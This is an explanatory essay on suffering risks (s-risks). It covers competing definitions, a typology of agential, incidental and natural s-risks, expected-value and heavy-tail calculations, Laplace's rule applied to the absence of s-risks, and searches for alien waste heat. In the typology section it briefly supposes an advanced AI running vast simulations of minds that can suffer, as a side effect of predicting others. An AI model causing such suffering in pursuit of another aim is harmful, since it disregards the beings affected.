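# Does the expected suffering from very improbable s-risks matter, and why might s-risks be rare?

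## What is an s-risk, and what is disputed about very improbable ones?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of an event that causes suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. The term is used in research on the long-term future, which for years dealt mainly with existential risks, events that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. Discussions of extinction leave out the possibility that intelligent life may survive, or leave artificial successors, and that the world that follows may contain unprecedented amounts of misery.

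Nobody has observed such an event, and the people who study s-risks do not say that any particular one is likely. They argue for paying attention to s-risks because, if enough beings would suffer badly enough, even a small chance of it deserves more weight than a likelier and milder harm. Critics doubt that the chance is big enough to matter, or deny that very small chances should decide what anyone does.

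The discussion of s-risks started with the essayist Brian Tomasik. His *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2015) argued that space colonization would probably increase total suffering, and recommended making sure that an intergalactic future is good over making sure that there is one. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term, made a general case for the topic in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). Max Daniel then introduced the idea to newcomers in a conference talk, *S-risks* (2017), and Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) provided the classification that most later authors use. The field has stayed small. In *'S-risks'*, a 2022 career profile for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide worked explicitly on the problem, so most writing on s-risks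 comes from people who already think them important.

### Three definitions

Daniel described the scale of an s-risk using two dimensions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies to risks in general. Scope is the number of individuals an event affects, and severity is how bad it is for each of them. A fatal car crash is severe but has a tiny scope. Inescapable torture for the rest of one's life is arguably more severe. Daniel placed s-risks at roughly the severity of factory farming, with a much larger scope, and defined them by severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

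Baumann reads this standard as requiring several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more suffering than exists now, and so denies that factory farming counts. By 2020, the number of land animals killed for meat had reached about 70 billion a year, according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023).

In *Review of the book*, Rozas (2023) points out an awkward consequence of counting total suffering, as Baumann does in *Avoiding the Worst*. If sentient beings filled the universe and all had wonderful lives apart from a very mild unpleasant sensation lasting a few minutes, then with enough beings the total suffering would pass any fixed threshold, and something close to utopia would count as a grave s-risk. Daniel's version avoids this problem because it includes the word "severe".

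The Center on Long-Term Risk now defines s-risks differently. In the current text of Althaus and Gloor's essay, last edited in 2019, s-risks are "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", and an amount is significant if it is large relative to expected future suffering. Only suffering that intelligent life from Earth might have some control over counts. Mild discomfort across a happy galaxy no longer qualifies as an s-risk, so long as worse things make up most of the expected suffering. But the threshold now depends on a forecast. If someone decides that one catastrophe is likelier than they had thought, their total expected suffering rises, and a smaller catastrophe can stop being an s-risk although nothing about it has changed.

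Hilton says in the 80,000 Hours profile that people often use "s-risk" in a third sense, to mean an outcome worse than human extinction. Whether an outcome meets that standard depends on ethics as well as on facts. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. The unhappy beings would outnumber the people alive today by more than a thousand trillion to one, so the event easily passes the historical test, and the Center on Long-Term Risk essay classes it as an s-risk. But there would also be ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. A classical utilitarian, who lets happiness make up for suffering, would much prefer this future to extinction, while someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would prefer extinction.

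So how likely an s-risk is depends on the definition. Hilton thinks the future will very likely contain at least some suffering, and could contain vastly more than Earth has seen, because there may be many more individuals living varied lives. The profile's guess is that outcomes worse than extinction are very improbable, much less likely than extinction. An argument can go wrong unnoticed if it combines the probability of an s-risk under the loose definition with the severity of one under the strict definition.

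### Agential, incidental and natural s-risks

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an agential s-risk, someone causes it on purpose, such as a sadistic ruler with technology that multiplies the harm one person can do. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other aim. For example, an advanced AI system might run enormous numbers of simulations to predict how others will act, and the simulated minds might be able to suffer. Natural s-risks involve no agent, as when wild animals go hungry, fall ill and eat one another on a great many planets. If human settlers had carried those animals there, Baumann would call the risk incidental.

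The line between agential and incidental s-risks is not always clear. Baumann discusses threats to create suffering under agential s-risks because an agent that carries out such a threat does so on purpose, even though it may care only about getting its way. Indifference is harder to classify. Baumann treats an agent who does not care about the suffering it causes as a source of incidental s-risks, while the 80,000 Hours profile lists indifference to other groups among the agential sources. This difference matters for the argument that s-risks must be rare because hardly anybody wants suffering. That argument applies directly to agents who aim at suffering, but it needs further steps to cover agents who merely tolerate it.

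Baumann also warns against treating the examples as a complete list. Medieval scholars could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb, and the scenarios described so far might be only a small fraction of s-risks.

### Expected suffering

An expected value is an average over possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. A lottery ticket that has a one-in-ten chance of paying 100 euros and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of 10 euros. This is the average payout per ticket if one buys a great many.

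Expected suffering works in the same way. List the possible futures, multiply the amount of suffering in each by its probability, and add up the results:

expected suffering = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + p₃S₃ + …

Here S₁ is the suffering in the first possible future and p₁ is its probability, and so on for the other futures. The formula assumes that suffering comes in units that can be added across individuals, which is contested.

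A catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance of causing 10^18 units of suffering has an expected suffering of 10^-6 × 10^18 = 10^12 units. This is the same as the expected suffering of a harm that is certain to cause 10^12 units. But out of a million equally likely futures, 999,999 contain none of the catastrophe's suffering, and the remaining one contains a million times as much as the certain harm would cause. Equal expected suffering does not settle whether a reasonable person must treat the two alike.

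A larger catastrophe does not always have greater expected suffering. If its probability falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, its expected suffering falls to 10^6 units, a millionth of the certain harm. The break-even probability is the certain harm divided by the catastrophe's harm, here 10^12 divided by 10^18, or one in a million. Someone who goes by expected value can therefore dismiss s-risks only by showing that they are rare enough to offset their size, which is harder to show the larger the imagined catastrophe is.

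There is a second quantity that people easily confuse with this one: the expected suffering that an action would prevent. If an action changes only the probability of a catastrophe, and leaves its size alone, the amount it prevents is

(probability without the action − probability with it) × suffering in the catastrophe.

Suppose a research project lowers the one-in-a-million probability by a thousandth of its value, or 10^-9. In expectation, it prevents 10^-9 × 10^18 = 10^9 units of suffering, out of the 10^12 that the risk contributes. A different project that is certain to prevent 10^10 units does ten times better, even though the s-risk contributes a hundred times more expected suffering than that project prevents. If the research doesn't change the probability, it prevents nothing, and if it backfires and raises the probability, it increases expected suffering.

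Daniel made the related point that preventing s-risks is not necessarily the best thing to do just because they are the worst risks. "Worst" here refers only to scope and severity, and one also has to know how probable a risk is, how much effort can reduce it, and how many people are already working on it. Baumann describes an extreme case, astronomical suffering in a part of the universe that nobody from Earth can ever reach. The expected amount of suffering might be huge, but on the ordinary view of cause and effect, nobody here could do anything about it.

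### The dispute about improbability

DiGiovanni divides the usual case for prioritizing s-risks into three premises. The first is that people ought to focus on the long-term future and can predictably improve it. The second is that reducing intense suffering is among the most important moral aims. The third is that the most effective way to reduce such suffering is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes rather than, for example, to remove the last traces of suffering from futures that are already fairly good.

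The third premise is open to challenge if s-risks are very improbable. It presupposes, in DiGiovanni's words, that the worst cases are "not so extremely unlikely as to be practically irrelevant", which DiGiovanni takes to mean that the expected suffering from s-risks is large. But expected suffering can be large even when the probability is small enough to seem irrelevant. A catastrophe of 10^30 units of suffering with a probability of 10^-15 has an expected suffering of 10^15 units, a thousand times more than in the example above, yet most people would call a one in a thousand trillion chance irrelevant. Someone can therefore accept that the expected suffering is large and still refuse to act on it. DiGiovanni notes that several philosophers defend this refusal because they think it is irrational to prioritize an arbitrarily small probability of a terrible outcome over a milder outcome that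 is much more likely.

DiGiovanni gives two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: we lack direct empirical evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have incentives to shape the future towards goals other than increasing suffering. DiGiovanni takes the second reason from work by Brauner and Grosse-Holz on the value of preventing extinction.

DiGiovanni answers both points by appealing to technology. Continued progress could let civilizations settle space, which would put far more resources and beings within their reach. It could also increase the capacity of powerful agents to cause suffering. DiGiovanni doesn't dispute the lack of precedent, but suggests that it exists because nobody has yet had the means. As for incentives, the added capacity matters if some agent has a reason to use it in a way that causes suffering, even if the agent doesn't want the suffering.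 DiGiovanni's model for how this can happen is the Industrial Revolution, which greatly accelerated economic growth and led, through factory farming, to the suffering of billions of animals.

None of this means that s-risks are probable, and DiGiovanni concedes that nobody has made a case that they are highly probable. Advocates make the more modest claim, as Baumann (2017) does in *S-risk FAQ*, that anyone who wants to set s-risks aside needs great confidence that the chance of one is negligible. Baumann thinks such confidence is hard to justify. Hilton leaves the question open in the 80,000 Hours profile and finds it plausible that the risks are low enough for people to focus on something else.

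Advocates also differ in how much they rely on expected value. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* grants that ignoring extremely small probabilities may be the only sane response to cases like Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an absurdly large and unlikely reward, but it argues that s-risks are too probable to ignore on those grounds. Daniel likewise says that the worry is not a version of Pascal's wager and that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. If these writers are right about the probability, they do not need the contested principle that any chance counts, however small.

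According to Rozas, Baumann takes the bolder position that preventing an s-risk could be the top priority at any probability above zero, if the outcome were bad enough. Rozas reports that most people find this very hard to accept, but admits that there is no good alternative to expected value theory yet. Rozas also suggests that if "s-risk" covers any possible future with substantial amounts of suffering, people who distrust tiny probabilities can work on likelier, less severe cases. But those cases need not be astronomical in scale, so the argument from sheer size is weaker for them.

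## How much of expected future suffering comes from the worst outcomes?

Expected suffering is a sum across possible futures, so a few terrible futures could account for most of it even if they are improbable. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann calls the claim that they do the extreme outcome dominance hypothesis and tries to make it precise enough to assess. If this is true, people who want to reduce expected suffering have a reason to study those futures in particular.

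### Measuring the concentration

We can rank the possible futures from worst to best and go down the list until the probabilities add up to some fraction q. These futures' share of expected suffering is the amount they contribute divided by the total. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, of which 99 contain one unit of suffering each and one contains 99 units. The worst 1% of futures then accounts for half of the expected suffering.

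Baumann suggests counting the hypothesis as true if the worst 1% of futures contain more than half of expected suffering, or if the worst 5% contain more than 80%, but admits that such cut-offs are arbitrary. Another option is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it equals twice the average share of expected suffering in the worst fraction q of futures, taken over all values of q from 0 to 1, minus 1. The result is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering, and close to 1 if a tiny fraction of futures contains nearly all of it. Baumann proposes a threshold of 0.75 and, for comparison, puts the Gini coefficient of global income between 0.61 and 0.68.

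Many familiar distributions fail these tests. The normal distribution (the bell curve) has hardly any weight far from its average. The exponential distribution has a Gini coefficient of 0.5, and the worst 1% of outcomes account for less than 6% of the total. Baumann finds two plausible candidates for strong concentration: the lognormal distribution with a high variance and the Pareto distribution with an index close to 1.

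### Deriving the shares

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the suffering in a future is lognormal, we can write it as S = M × e^(σZ), where M is the median amount, Z is a standard normal variable (average 0, standard deviation 1) and σ sets the spread. Each one-unit increase in Z multiplies the suffering by e^σ, which is about 2.7 for σ = 1, 7.4 for σ = 2 and 20 for σ = 3.

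The worst fraction q consists of the futures in which Z exceeds z, the (1 − q) quantile of the standard normal. For the worst 1%, z is about 2.33. To find the share, weight each future's probability by its suffering. If φ is the bell curve's density, completing the square gives

e^(σt) × φ(t) = e^(σ²/2) × φ(t − σ).

So weighting by suffering slides the whole bell curve σ units towards the bad end and multiplies it by a constant. The constant appears in the total as well and cancels, which leaves

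share of the worst fraction q = Φ(σ − z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Half of all expected suffering therefore comes from futures more than σ standard deviations worse than the median. Those are the worst 16% of futures for σ = 1, the worst 2.3% for σ = 2 and the worst 0.13% for σ = 3.

In a Pareto distribution, the probability of exceeding an amount s falls as a power of s: P(S > s) = (k/s)^α, where k is the smallest possible amount and α is the index. A lower index means a heavier tail. The amount that a future exceeds with probability u is k × u^(−1/α). Integrating this from u = 0 to q, and dividing by the integral from 0 to 1, gives

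share of the worst fraction q = q^(1 − 1/α), provided that α is above 1.

With α = 1.1, the worst 10% of futures account for 81% of the expected suffering, the worst 1% account for 81% of that, and so on for each further factor of ten.

| Distribution | Suffering at the edge of the worst 1%, relative to the median | Share of the worst 1% | Share of the worst one in a million | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
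| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 10 times | 9% | under 0.01% | 0.52 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 105 times | 37% | 0.3% | 0.84 |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 1,070 times | 75% | 4% | 0.97 |
| Lognormal, σ = 5 | 110,000 times | 99.6% | 60% | above 0.99 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 14 times | 22% | 1% | 0.50 |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 35 times | 66% | 28% | 0.83 |

If suffering across possible futures follows a lognormal distribution, the worst 1% of futures account for more than half of expected suffering only when σ exceeds 2.33. At that threshold, a future at the edge of the worst 1% contains about 50,000 times as much suffering as one at the edge of the mildest 1%. For the worst one in a million to account for more than half, σ has to exceed 4.75, and that ratio rises to about four billion. So the worst 1% of futures can dominate even if one-in-a-million futures contribute very little. With σ = 3, for example, the worst 1%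 account for three quarters of expected suffering and the worst millionth for only 4%.

The Pareto case is less reassuring. With α = 1.1, the worst millionth of futures account for 28% of expected suffering, because each time the probability falls tenfold, the suffering rises about eightfold. Yet a future at the edge of the worst 1% is only 35 times worse than the median, a smaller gap than in the lognormal case with σ = 2. So we can't infer how much the rarest futures contribute from how much ordinary futures differ from one another.

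The tests also give conflicting results. A lognormal distribution reaches Baumann's Gini threshold of 0.75 at σ = 1.63, when the worst 1% of outcomes account for only 24% of expected suffering. The share from a fixed fraction of the worst outcomes is the better measure here, because the dispute is about the far tail and the Gini coefficient reflects the whole distribution.

### Wars, disasters and crimes

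Nobody can observe the distribution of possible futures, so Baumann starts by asking whether the worst cases dominate in other bad things. War is the best-supported example. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) analysed 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties. Their fitted tail corresponds to a Pareto index of about 0.67. With an index of 1 or less, an unbounded Pareto distribution has an infinite average, and the share formula no longer applies. When they repeatedly deleted up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, the index stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the samples, so the result did not depend on a few doubtful records.

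The true average can't be infinite, because no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore took the world population, then 7.2 billion, as a ceiling. They transformed the casualty figures so that this ceiling lay at infinity, fitted the tail to the transformed figures, and converted the result back. After scaling past wars up to today's population, they estimated an average of about 37 million casualties for conflicts with at least 145,000. The average in the historical record is about 18 million. The estimate is higher because the fitted tail allows for wars worse than any in the data, where no conflict killed more than 19% of the people then alive.

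Moving the ceiling from 7.2 to 9 billion raised the estimate only to about 40 million. For future suffering, though, nobody knows the ceiling to within many factors of ten. If the tail is as heavy as the one for wars, a ceiling a thousand times higher would make the average roughly thirteen times larger. Cirillo notes in the war section of the review *Forecasting* (2020) that a ceiling guarantees a finite average but that it may still be hard to estimate.

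Natural disasters show a similar pattern. *The Long Tail of Disaster* ranks the costliest ones and finds that doubling the rank roughly halves the cost, which corresponds to a Pareto index near 1. If 100 disasters followed that rule exactly, the costliest would account for about 19% of their combined cost. *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, a monograph from the research institute Resources for the Future, includes damage and deaths from natural catastrophes among its examples of fat-tailed distributions.

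Baumann concludes that it makes sense to concentrate on severe disasters, but observes that people do not spend much time on the most extreme ones they can imagine, such as an earthquake that kills half the population. Crime is a more mixed case. A murder is far worse than a theft, but it isn't obvious that the worst crimes cause most of the total harm, and police forces devote a large part of their resources to them, but not all. Baumann takes these examples as moderate support for focusing on worst cases. Some of this evidence is weak, because police budgets reflect not only where the harm is but also which crimes officers can solve and what voters want, and people may ignore giant earthquakes simply because they have never seen one.

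A heavy tail of events is also different from a heavy tail of futures. The war data suggest that a few wars cause a large part of all war deaths within one history, whereas the hypothesis of extreme outcome dominance compares whole histories. If harms are numerous and similar in size, they partly average out, and total harm varies less between possible histories than single harms do. This averaging largely fails with a tail as heavy as the one for wars, because the biggest war can outweigh all the others in its century. The war data are therefore relevant to the hypothesis, while a moderately uneven list of crimes hardly is.

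The same gap affects Baumann's last comparison, which is with the suffering humans cause today. DiGiovanni calls the rise of factory farming a single event that plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. Baumann is less sure that factory farming dwarfs other sources, given industrial fishing, insect farming and the animals that people harm incidentally. Baumann acknowledges that this comparison is about sources of suffering rather than scenarios, but expects the two to go together, because today's sources were once possible future scenarios.

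### How widely do possible futures differ?

Baumann doubts that expected suffering differs by more than perhaps six orders of magnitude between one state of the world and another. He considers two reasons why future suffering might be more concentrated in the worst outcomes than the harm from wars or disasters is, and finds neither persuasive. The first is that most futures plausibly contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, so a few could be many orders of magnitude worse. But war deaths also span many orders of magnitude. The second is that people have described specific ways extreme suffering could come about, including threats. But people can also tell detailed stories about a third world war, and large-scale threats seem very unlikely to materialize.

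Six orders of magnitude would make the hypothesis true on one reading of that figure. If a factor of a million separates the mildest 1% of futures from the worst 1%, σ is about 3, and the worst 1% hold roughly 74% of expected suffering. If the same factor separates the mildest one in a million from the worst one in a million, σ is about 1.45, and the worst 1% hold only 19%. In both cases, the worst one in a million hold at most 4%.

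Baumann proposes modelling the amount of future suffering as a product of many independent factors, such as how much powerful actors cooperate or fight and which values they hold. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a bell curve, so the product is roughly lognormal. How large σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, would be is an open question. Because variances add, four independent lognormal factors with σ = 1 each give a product with σ = 2.

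The result depends heavily on the assumption that the four factors are independent, but conflict and callous values may well occur together. If each pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, σ would rise from 2 to about 3.2, and the worst 1% of futures would account for 80% of expected suffering instead of 37%. The lognormal curve also leaves out futures without any suffering, such as those in which all life has ended. If half of all futures were like that, and σ were 2 among the others, the worst 1% overall would account for 48%. A smooth curve may also miss a kind of catastrophe that isn't just a more extreme version of ordinary bad futures. The model helps show which assumptions matter, but it gives little reason to trust any particular percentage.

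### Suffering as it turns out and suffering to be expected

Baumann's moderate view depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is a complete future, with every fact settled, suffering may be distributed extremely unevenly across outcomes simply because nobody knows how large the universe is or whether we live in a simulation. Baumann thinks it more useful to compare possible states of the world at some later point, such as when civilization has become stable. Each state includes things like the balance of power between different values, the degree of cooperation and the level of technology. Its suffering is the amount we would expect to follow from it given what we know today, averaged over the big unanswered questions.

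Suppose that the universe has a 1% chance of being a million times larger than people think, with a million times as much suffering in it, and that civilization is equally likely to end up cooperative or hostile. Suppose also that a hostile civilization causes ten times as much suffering as a cooperative one in a universe of either size. If we group the possibilities by outcome, the 1% of cases with a huge universe account for more than 99.9% of expected suffering. If we instead group them into two states of the world, cooperative and hostile, the hostile state accounts for ten elevenths. Total expected suffering is the same in both calculations, but it is much less concentrated in the second because a huge universe is equally likely in either state.

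In the lognormal model, the shift can matter just as much. Suppose σ is 3 for the suffering that actually occurs, so the variance of its logarithm is 9. If 5 of that 9 comes from questions about the universe unrelated to the state of civilization, differences between states account for the remaining 4. Their σ is therefore 2, and the share of expected suffering from the worst 1% falls from 75% to 37%.

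The comparison between states is usually the relevant one for choosing what to work on, because people may be able to affect how far civilizations cooperate but cannot affect the size of the universe. On this basis, Baumann finds only moderate support for extreme outcome dominance, but considers it more likely to hold for the suffering that actually occurs. The practical conclusion is to devote a significant part of the available resources to worst cases, so far as people can do anything about them, and the rest to other outcomes.

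Even if expected suffering is strongly concentrated in the worst outcomes, those outcomes may include many different scenarios. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, an essay by Magnus Vinding, illustrates this with the distributions of wealth and word use. In 2007, the richest 1% of Americans held 35% of the country's wealth, close to the 37% that the top 1% would hold under a lognormal distribution with σ = 2. But that 1% was about three million people who had made their money in many different industries. In a standard collection of American English texts, 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, account for half of all the words used. The worst 1% of futures could be just as varied, and someone trying to prevent 135 different kinds of catastrophe would not have a narrow focus.

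### A tail on the other side

The calculations so far concern how much suffering futures contain. Human civilization's effect on that amount is a different quantity, and it is negative if humanity prevents more suffering than it causes. "S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed", an essay by Vinding and Baumann in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, argues that a civilization able to cause vast suffering should also be able to prevent it. Much of the suffering humanity might prevent would otherwise be caused by alien civilizations. The distribution of humanity's impact therefore has two tails, one for suffering caused and one for suffering prevented.

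Vinding and Baumann think the tails are probably unequal, with more suffering caused than averted. The size of the difference depends largely on whether other civilizations will exist in the part of the universe humanity can affect. As a starting point, they imagine N civilizations that together cause an amount S of suffering. Without further information, humanity is a random draw from that group and causes S/N in expectation. They compare this with a randomly chosen person's effect on animals. The average person adds to animal suffering by eating meat, but some people reduce it through advocacy and a few greatly increase it.

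The S/N figure leaves out what would happen without humanity. Vinding quotes an estimate by the researcher Lukas Finnveden that depends on the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule for reasoning from one's own existence. On that estimate, other civilizations will on average have colonized 95% of the reachable universe by the time anyone from Earth arrives. Without us, they would eventually reach about 70% of the remaining 5%, and the rest would stay empty. If humanity settled that 5% and caused as much suffering per region as an average civilization, about 70% of that suffering would replace what others would have caused, and the other 30% would be a net addition.

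These numbers are speculative, and the second tail is much smaller if there are no aliens. But the structure of the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Preventing human extinction may increase the suffering humans cause and reduce the suffering others cause, so it could make s-risks better or worse overall. Better values and more cooperation seem to help in both tails, which is why Vinding and Baumann favour them.

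### When the expectation does not exist

If both tails are heavy enough, the average is undefined. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) argues that this may be our situation, even if every possible future contains only a finite amount of good and bad.

A known example is the Pasadena game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. The probability of taking n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value would be 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. But adding the same terms in a different order can produce any total. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any gamble that includes even a small chance of playing it.

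Wilkinson's more realistic case starts with life spreading into clusters that eventually become too far apart to affect one another. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and it is at least as likely to found one as to die out. The total value of the future is proportional to the clusters' combined lifespan, and is positive or negative depending on whether life in them is good or miserable on average. Wilkinson's 2022 working paper of the same title uses a simple approximation for the case in which clusters die and reproduce at equal rates. In this approximation, the probability density falls as |v|^(−3/2), where v is total value. Each tail then behaves like a Pareto distribution with an index of one half, which is heavier than the tail for wars.

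The expected number of cluster-years would be finite if clusters died even slightly faster than they reproduced, or if growth had a firm physical limit, as war deaths do. Wilkinson replies that nobody knows of such a limit. Any nonzero probability that the model is right leaves the overall expected value undefined.

For someone who counts only suffering, the bad tail is still a problem because its expected suffering is infinite. Any group of worst futures, however small, has infinite expected suffering, while all the milder futures together have a finite amount, so it makes no sense to say that the worst 1% account for 66% or 75% of the total. This is the most radical form of extreme outcome dominance, but plain expected value can't rank actions that each leave some chance of this tail. They all have infinite expected suffering, even if one makes the tail a thousand times less likely than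 another does.

Wilkinson regards this inability to compare options as absurd, since it extends to the choice between two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future. Weighing very large gains and losses differently would restore comparisons, but Wilkinson looks for a remedy that leaves expected value theory unchanged wherever it already works. Relative Expectation Theory compares the two options' outcomes at each rank, such as median with median and worst with worst, and averages the differences. It ranks saving a child above doing nothing when the distant future is equally uncertain either way. It fails when the options differ in the probability that life survives.

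A stronger proposal, Invariant Value Theory, cuts off an equally small probability at the best and worst ends, averages the rest, and checks whether that average converges as the cuts shrink towards zero. A version that applies this procedure to the differences between two options handles all of Wilkinson's test cases, but it violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which is better. It also implies that even a tiny increase in the chance that future lives are good on average outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now. Wilkinson suspects that no faithful extension of expected value theory can avoid that implication.

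So if expected suffering is undefined, percentages like those in the table are undefined too, but we can still compare some actions. An action that lowers the amount of suffering at every rank of the distribution is an improvement, however heavy the tail. Harder choices require a stronger theory, and Wilkinson concedes that Invariant Value Theory might also fail under more complicated models of the future.

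## What does it show that no s-risk has ever been observed?

Nobody can check a curve of possible futures against data, but people can search the past, and nobody has found an s-risk in it. How much this lowers the probability of a future one depends on whether we would have seen one by now if s-risks were likely. Bayes' rule expresses this in one line:

P(H | none seen) = P(none seen | H) × P(H) / P(none seen)

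Suppose the hypothesis that s-risks are common starts with a probability of 10%, and that we would certainly have seen none if it were false. If we would have had a 90% chance of seeing an s-risk by now if the hypothesis were true, then seeing none lowers its probability from 10% to 1.1%. If that chance were only 1%, seeing none would lower the probability only to 9.9%.

The absence of s-risks from Earth's history is partly a matter of definition. On Daniel's definition, an s-risk must involve vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. That total includes the suffering from every past event here, so none of them could qualify, however dangerous the world is. A fairer test is whether any event ever caused far more suffering than all of history before it. The answer still seems to be no, although factory farming may have come closest.

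### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace's rule of succession is the classic method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces it to Bayes, Price and Laplace, and notes that Venn, Keynes and many others later ridiculed it.

The rule assumes a series of similar trials, each with the same unknown chance p of producing the event, and treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. The probability of n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p. For n + m trials without the event, the average is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the probability that the next m trials stay clean after n clean ones, and subtracting that from 1 gives

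chance of at least one event in the next m trials = m/(n + m + 1).

If we treat each of the 5,000 years of recorded history as a trial, the chance of an s-risk in the next 1,000 years is 1,000/6,001, or about 1 in 6. This estimate is far too high to justify dismissing s-risks, but it is also very sensitive to its assumptions.

One weakness is that the length of a trial can change the result. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have recorded no earthquakes in ten years. The one who treats the decade as a single trial puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1 in 3, while the one who treats each year as a trial gets 10 in 21. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. After a time T without the event, the chance of seeing it within a further time t is t/(T + t). For an s-risk in the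 next 1,000 years, this again gives 1 in 6, so the choice between years and centuries hardly matters here. The starting date matters much more, since counting the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed lowers the chance to about 1 in 200.

The starting assumption has an even larger effect. The LessWrong post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule gives an event a 50% chance of happening in the first trial, and therefore tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events. With years as trials, the rule initially gives odds of 5,000 to 1 against going as long as we have without an s-risk. If we instead give a 50% probability to s-risks being impossible, and apply Laplace's rule to the other 50%, the absence of s-risks so far is such strong evidence for impossibility that the chance of one in the next 1,000 years falls from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 30,000.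 Sevilla and Erdil warn that their own formula also tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events, because it in effect adds one imaginary occurrence to the data. They expect it to do worst when there is good reason to think the event takes a long time to arrive and the period of observation has been short.

### What counts as a trial?

All of these estimates assume that an s-risk was as likely in the year 3000 BC as it will be in the year 2500. This kind of assumption is reasonable for some dangers. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, apply Laplace's rule to human extinction from natural causes. Nature has not changed much in 10,000 years, so they count 100 centuries without extinction and estimate a chance of at most about 1% for the next one. They do not apply this estimate to engineered pandemics, nuclear winter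 or advanced AI, because those causes did not exist for most of the period.

The same reasoning applies to s-risks. No Bronze Age king could have caused suffering on an astronomical scale, however cruel or careless he was, so the absence of s-risks in those years is not evidence about what happens once someone can. If a trial is a civilization able to cause an s-risk, history contains no trials. With n = 0 and m = 1, Laplace's rule gives one half, which is its starting assumption.

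We could also count technologies. *A toy model for technological existential risk* treats each invention as a ball drawn from an urn, where black balls are technologies that destroy civilization. Humanity has drawn no black balls so far. If it had drawn 1,000 balls, the chance of at least one black ball in the next 100 would be 100/1,101, or about 9%. This method is better suited to dangers that come from new capabilities, but it assumes that the next inventions will resemble earlier ones, and a technology for creating minds may have little in common with inventions like the plough. The result also depends on which technologies count as black balls. Someone who thinks the methods of factory farming were a moral catastrophe would say that humanity has already drawn one, which doubles the estimated chance that the next ball is black.

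So what we can infer from never having observed an s-risk depends almost entirely on the reference class, the set of cases we treat as similar. The absence of s-risks so far is good evidence against causes that have been active all along, such as a natural process on Earth that suddenly multiplies suffering a thousandfold, but it provides very little evidence about civilizations that can settle space or run vast numbers of artificial minds.

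### The search for other civilizations

Humanity may have no experience of such civilizations, but they might have existed elsewhere. A civilization that collects a large share of its galaxy's starlight must eventually give off that energy as heat, which astronomers can look for in infrared light.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set limits on this heat for 19,617 galaxies. If a fraction f of galaxies contained a detectable civilization, the chance of finding none in N galaxies would be about e^(−fN). This chance drops to 5% when fN = 3, so finding none puts f below 3/N with 95% confidence. On this basis, Huang and colleagues conclude that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies turn starlight equal to a fifth or more of the Milky Way's total into heat at around room temperature.

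They excluded galaxies whose colours suggest bursts of star formation or an active black hole, although a galaxy full of technology could look similar. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, kept such galaxies in a much smaller sample of 129 and modelled the stars, dust and black hole in each. They also added artificial signals to the data to measure how often their method would detect a real one. None of the 129 showed signs of technology, and they conclude that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies host a civilization that captures a quarter of its galaxy's starlight.

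A search of five million nearby stars also found no confirmed Dyson spheres, which are swarms of structures that collect a star's light. It did find a handful of candidates, but according to *Project Hephaistos* (2026), the leading explanation for their excess heat is now that a distant galaxy lies behind each star. Dorminey (2026), in *NASA's Webb Telescope Rules Out Two New Dyson Sphere Candidates*, reports that observations by the James Webb Space Telescope ruled out two candidates for this reason.

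These search results are equally consistent with many civilizations having arisen and none having expanded, and with hardly any having arisen at all. They would be reassuring if we knew the first was true, because something would then seem to reliably prevent civilizations from reaching the scale that most s-risks require.

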